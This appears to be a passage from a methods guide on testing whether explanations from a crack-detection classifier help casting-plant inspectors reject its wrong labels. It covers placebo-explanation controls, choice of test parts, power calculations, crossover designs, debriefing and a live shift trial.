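Both sentences have 14 words and the same grammar, but the second tells the inspector nothing beyond the label. Each comparison between arms answers a different question:

- Written against empty justification: does the content of the sentence help?
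- Empty justification against decision alone: does having any sentence at all change what inspectors do?
- Written justification against decision alone: what would the plant gain or lose by adding the sentences?
- Typicality display against decision alone: what would it gain or lose by adding the display?

The last comparison can't separate the effect of the mark from that of the two photographs. A fifth arm with the photographs but no mark would separate them, if the plant had enough inspectors. Comparing the typicality display with the written justification shows which works better, but not why, because they differ in both format and information.

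The empty justification is worth including because people do act on such sentences. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who saw real explanations did, and so did four of the ten who saw empty ones, such as a statement that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The groups were tiny, but without the empty explanations, the researchers would have credited the whole change to the content of the real ones.

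Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that comparing an explanation with no explanation is an inadequate test, because almost any explanation will please people more than none. Their next experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction*, only partly supports this. It taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. On the final test, people who had seen informative explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty ones and 2.9 for those who had seen none. The informative and empty groups were equally satisfied with the AI that had taught them, but people who had seen empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who had seen none.

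The control sentence has to make sense for the part being inspected without giving any reason for the label. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A sentence written for another part would cause the same problem. For example, it might mention a jagged edge on a part that has none, which would lead inspectors to reject correct labels. The real justification would then look effective only because the control had misled inspectors.

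### Choosing the parts

In the Siemens experiment, each worker saw only five wrong decisions, so one answer changed their error rejection rate by 20 percentage points. The casting plant could show operators 200 photographs, including 20 that the classifier got wrong. Ten could be cracks labelled "sound" and ten scratches labelled "cracked". The plant should report results for the two kinds of error separately as well as together, because only a missed crack can reach a customer.

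The 20 should be real classifier errors, confirmed by X-raying the parts or cutting them open. Errors that inspectors caught in the past are the easiest to collect, but using only those would make the test too easy. A better source is a random sample of parts that the plant X-rays regardless of what the classifier and the inspector said. The set should also include difficult cases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard.

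That experiment is also a good model for the practice round and the order of questions. Participants first answered ten practice questions, including two that the AI got wrong. They then answered 30 test questions, including six, randomly placed, that the AI got wrong. The plant should give inspectors similar practice and tell them that the classifier can be wrong.

It is harder to decide whether to tell inspectors after each part if they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people received feedback and worse results when they did not. The studies may have differed in other ways, but a test with constant feedback could easily make an explanation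 look more useful than it would be on a line where inspectors seldom learn whether they were right. The plant could give feedback only during practice.

With 20 errors in 200 parts, the classifier in the experiment is wrong 10% of the time. If its real error rate is 2%, 200 of every 10,000 parts would have wrong labels. If the display led inspectors to reject 75% of wrong labels instead of 60%, they would catch 30 more errors. If they also accepted 97% of right labels instead of 98%, they would needlessly overrule 98 more. The plant can use these numbers to decide whether the display is worth having only if the two rates stay the same when errors are rare. They may not, because inspectors who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

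The plant therefore needs a separate estimate at the real error rate. Each inspector could judge another 200 photographs containing only four errors. This block should come first, on a different day, because people who have just seen an error in every ten parts may be unusually wary. With 24 inspectors per arm, this gives 96 judgements of wrong decisions in each arm, enough to estimate a 60% rejection rate to within about 11 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to compare the arms, but it would reveal a large drop in vigilance.

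### Predicting the classifier, not the part

A forward simulation test can show whether inspectors have learned how the classifier behaves. The difficulty is that the classifier is usually right, so an inspector who ignores the explanations and judges the part will usually predict it correctly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, solved this by using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. For the castings, 16 photographs would be enough:

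| | Classifier says "cracked" | Classifier says "sound" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part is cracked | 4 | 4 |
| Part is sound | 4 | 4 |

Inspectors should predict the classifier's answers on a set of photographs where it is right half the time and answers "cracked" half the time. An inspector who judges every part perfectly but knows nothing about the classifier then scores 50%, and so does one who always answers "cracked". If the classifier were right on 90% of the photographs, the perfect inspector would score 90%. Brorsson and colleagues recommend the same balance for control rooms, after most of their operators ignored the explanations and predicted the process itself.

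The 16 photographs must appear without explanations, because a sentence beginning "This is a crack" reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal had people study 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and then predict its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. The change in their scores measures the effect of the explanations, though practice also improves the second score. In the plant's experiment, the decision-alone arm would show how much practice contributes.

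One study tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students with some training in computing or statistics, and clear gains were rare. A list of weighted features improved the students' predictions of the output by 11 points on tables of personal data. In another version of the test, students saw a case with its output and explanation, then predicted the output after a change to the case. Showing the most similar prototype improved these predictions by about 10 points. For the castings, a tester could ask inspectors how the classifier would label the same part on a grey conveyor. An inspector who has understood that the classifier relies on the blue conveyor should get this right.

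The practice round, the two main blocks and the forward simulation test need 34 different classifier errors. At an error rate of 2%, the plant would have to establish the true condition of about 1,700 parts to find them. If that costs too much, engineers can photograph known cracks and scratches in conditions where the classifier often fails, such as poor light. The classifier's mistakes on these photographs would still be real errors, but they wouldn't represent the usual mixture of errors at the plant.

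### What to measure

| Measure | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Share of wrong decisions that inspectors reject | The main result |
| Share of right decisions that they accept | Whether they are judging better or just agreeing more or less often |
| Time per part | Whether the display fits the pace of the line |
| Predictions of hidden outputs | Whether they have learned how the classifier behaves |
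| Recall of the stated reason | Whether they read it at all |
| Ratings of clarity, trust and usefulness | Whether they are likely to put up with the display |

The first two rates have to stay separate because an explanation can raise overall accuracy while making people catch fewer errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) plots them against each other. With every kind of support it tested, people agreed with correct predictions much more often than they recovered from wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

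The persuasive explanations in that study also made response times longer and more variable. Slow judgements on a few parts could hold up the line without raising the average much, so the plant should also report response times for the slowest 5% of judgements.

If the written justifications make no difference, a recall question can help show whether inspectors didn't read them or the content didn't help, since the two problems have different remedies. After the last photograph, the screen could go blank and the inspector could be asked what reason it had just shown. It is best to ask each inspector only once, because anyone who expects the question will start reading more carefully.

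Ratings come last, and the plant should not combine them with the other measures into one score. In the meal experiments, 62% of the people who predicted the AI's answers preferred to see similar meals. Most of those who judged the meals themselves preferred the ingredient list, which made them worse at catching errors. Hase and Bansal found no sign that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people rated a display of predicted probabilities as clearer than the explanations, but there was no statistical evidence that either improved on the AI's prediction alone.

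Ratings are sometimes related to performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with their trust in it and modestly with their accuracy. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who did better on the test were more satisfied with the practice, whichever explanations they had seen, which suggests that they were partly rating their own success. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with accurate prediction only when the explanations were completely correct. This limits the usefulness of ratings, because a warning from a plant's inspectors would be most useful when the explanations are faulty.

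Baer and colleagues also found that less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. The plant should therefore look at each inspector's results as well as the averages. If inspectors reject 70% of wrong labels on average, everyone could be catching most errors, or a few inspectors could be accepting almost every label.

### How many inspectors?

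Suppose that inspectors reject 60% of wrong decisions without the written justification, and the plant wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. With 24 inspectors per arm and 20 wrong decisions each, an arm produces 480 judgements. These are worth less than 480 judgements from different people, because some inspectors reject nearly everything and others very little. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the sample:

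design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wrong decisions per inspector, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same inspector. If ρ is 0.1, the inspectors' underlying rejection rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 480 judgements carry as much information as 480 / 2.9 ≈ 166 independent ones.

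The standard error of the difference between the two arms is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 166 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 166) ≈ 0.051

A true difference of 0.15 is 2.95 standard errors. The result is statistically significant if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens about 84% of the time, so the power of the experiment is about 84%.

| Inspectors per arm | Equivalent independent judgements | Power | 95% interval if the observed rise is 15 points |
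| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 48 | 36% | −3 to 33 points |
| 14 | 97 | 62% | 2 to 28 points |
| 24 | 166 | 84% | 5 to 25 points |
| 40 | 276 | 97% | 7 to 23 points |

The figure for seven inspectors is optimistic, because the normal approximation works badly with so few people. The true power is nearer 30%.

Showing each inspector more parts can't fully make up for having few inspectors. With seven inspectors per arm, power would stay below 50% even if they judged an unlimited number of wrong decisions, because the experiment would still compare the habits of only seven people with those of another seven. Power also depends heavily on ρ. With 24 inspectors per arm, it is 95% if ρ is 0.05 and 63% if ρ is 0.2. The pilot can give a rough estimate of ρ, and the plant should plan for a somewhat higher value.

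Four arms of 24 would need 96 inspectors, twice as many as Senoner and colleagues had in their final sample. They call their experiment well powered because the effect turned out to be large, but a plant has to choose its sample size before it knows the effect. It also has to choose a main comparison, because testing three with a suitably stricter significance threshold lowers the power of each from 84% to about 71%. If a plant has enough inspectors for only two arms and wants to know whether to install written justifications, it should compare them with the decision alone. Researchers who want to know whether the content of the justifications matters should compare them with empty justifications instead.

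Forward simulation needs even larger groups. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants who were shown eight concepts varied widely in the share of outputs they predicted correctly, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. If inspectors vary as much, a test with 24 inspectors per arm could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, so forward simulation should be a secondary measure.

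The analysis should allow for differences between parts as well as inspectors, since some cracks are easier to see than others. One suitable model is

log-odds of rejecting a wrong decision = baseline + effect of the arm + inspector + part

where the last two terms vary randomly. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, use a model of this kind, with a random term for each case because the same cases appear in every condition.

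The plant should write down its main comparison, its analysis and its rules for excluding people before it collects any data, as both Senoner and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues did. Its main result should include everyone who completes the session, because inspectors who misunderstand the display will still be working on the line after the test. In their online study, Sixt and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task, including anyone who twice failed a comprehension quiz. That makes sense for testing what an explanation can achieve when people understand the task.

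### What a small plant can do

A plant with 14 inspectors would learn much more from a crossover design than from two separate groups of seven. In a crossover, each inspector judges half of the parts with the written justification and half without it, so a habit such as rejecting nearly everything affects both halves and cancels out in the comparison. With ten wrong decisions in each half, power is about 82%, compared with 36% for separate groups. The 82% figure assumes that the justification helps every inspector equally. If its effect varies between inspectors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the crossover's power falls to about 72%.

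The weakness of a crossover is that the first half can affect the second. An inspector who has learned from the justifications to look for a jagged edge will probably keep looking for one after they are removed, which makes the justifications seem less useful than they are. Half of the inspectors should therefore start with the justifications and half without them, and the plant should swap the two sets of parts between the groups. If the inspectors who started with justifications later do much better without them than the other group did at the start, they have carried over what they learned. The empty justification doesn't suit this design, because inspectors who see it straight after real reasons are likely to notice that it is empty.

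Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs. Participants who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session, while separate groups saw either the AI's answer without an explanation or no AI.

Several plants can also pool their results. Three plants with 14 inspectors each could form two arms of 21, which gives a power of about 79%. Each plant should randomise its own inspectors, so that a difference between plants isn't mistaken for an effect of the display. The plants also need to use the same classifier, display and definition of a crack.

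Adding engineers from the office to enlarge the sample would be a mistake. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer and then saw an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it in 73% of cases, compared with 37% for those with experience. Including engineers could therefore make a misleading sentence look much safer than it would be for inspectors.

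Language models are an even cheaper substitute. Lukassen and colleagues had two models judge forecasts of a household's electricity use in place of non-expert readers. In the first of five experiments, the models judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. In another experiment, the explanations seemed to make them worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. These results are a reason for caution about written explanations, but the study had no human participants, so it can't show that people would respond the same way. A plant could use such models to find badly worded sentences, but not to estimate how many errors its inspectors would reject.

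Whatever the design, a small plant should report an interval as well as whether the result was significant. If seven inspectors per arm show a rise of 15 points, the interval runs from a slight harm to a very large benefit, so the plant can't tell whether the justifications work. The first experiment by Lukassen and colleagues has the same limitation. Its interval for the effect of adding the written explanation runs from roughly halving the odds of a right answer to raising them by about half, so the explanation could be seriously harmful or useful.

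The interval is easier to use if the plant decides beforehand what rise would justify the cost, say 5 points. The plant should install the justifications if the whole interval lies above 5, and can drop them if the whole interval lies below 5. Otherwise it needs more data, which it can get by repeating the test when new inspectors arrive or another plant joins.

### False explanations and debriefing

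The four arms above include no invented explanations, although the classifier's own reasons may be mistaken. To measure how strongly convincing but invented reasons lead operators to accept wrong labels, a researcher could also write reasons that the classifier never used and attach them to some of its errors.

Trials that show inspectors false explanations should use only photographs of parts that have already left production. On a live line, an inspector who believes a false explanation can release a cracked casting, and the people who will use that casting never agreed to be part of an experiment. Inspectors who discover the deception may also stop believing true explanations, which could make the system less useful to the plant.

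False reasons may also leave people confused after the session, as they seem to have done in the architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Even without falsified reasons, an inspector in the plant's experiment sees 20 wrong labels in the main block, some with plausible justifications. Before returning to the line, every inspector should see the mislabelled parts again with their true condition and learn which reasons were false or empty. An inspector who accepted a crack labelled "sound" should have time to look at the X-ray and ask questions.

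Inspectors talk to each other, so an early debriefing could give away the answers. The plant can reduce this risk by testing a whole shift on the same day, asking people not to discuss the parts until everyone has finished, and only then explaining how the arms differed. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, because inspectors who fear for their jobs may behave differently in the test.

### The trial on shift

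The plant tests only the best display on the live line, comparing it with showing operators the classifier's decision alone. Before each shift, a computer decides at random whether the display will be on. The plant keeps its usual later checks and agrees beforehand to switch the display off if those checks start finding more missed cracks.

To measure both rates, the plant has to know the true condition of some parts. It can X-ray every part on which the inspector and the classifier disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Without the random sample, it would never find the errors that inspectors accept. These errors are rare, however. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of parts and inspectors reject 60% of its errors, X-raying 500 parts on which they agree will find only about four accepted errors. A trial of a few weeks therefore can't replace the experiment for measuring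 how often inspectors reject errors, unless the plant already X-rays most of its castings.

Unlike the photographs, the trial can show whether inspectors keep up with the line, whether the benefit fades once the display is no longer new, and what happens when the plant introduces a new product or the camera lens gets dirty. The trial should run for at least several weeks, and an engineer should repeat the faithfulness check whenever the classifier, the camera or the product changes.
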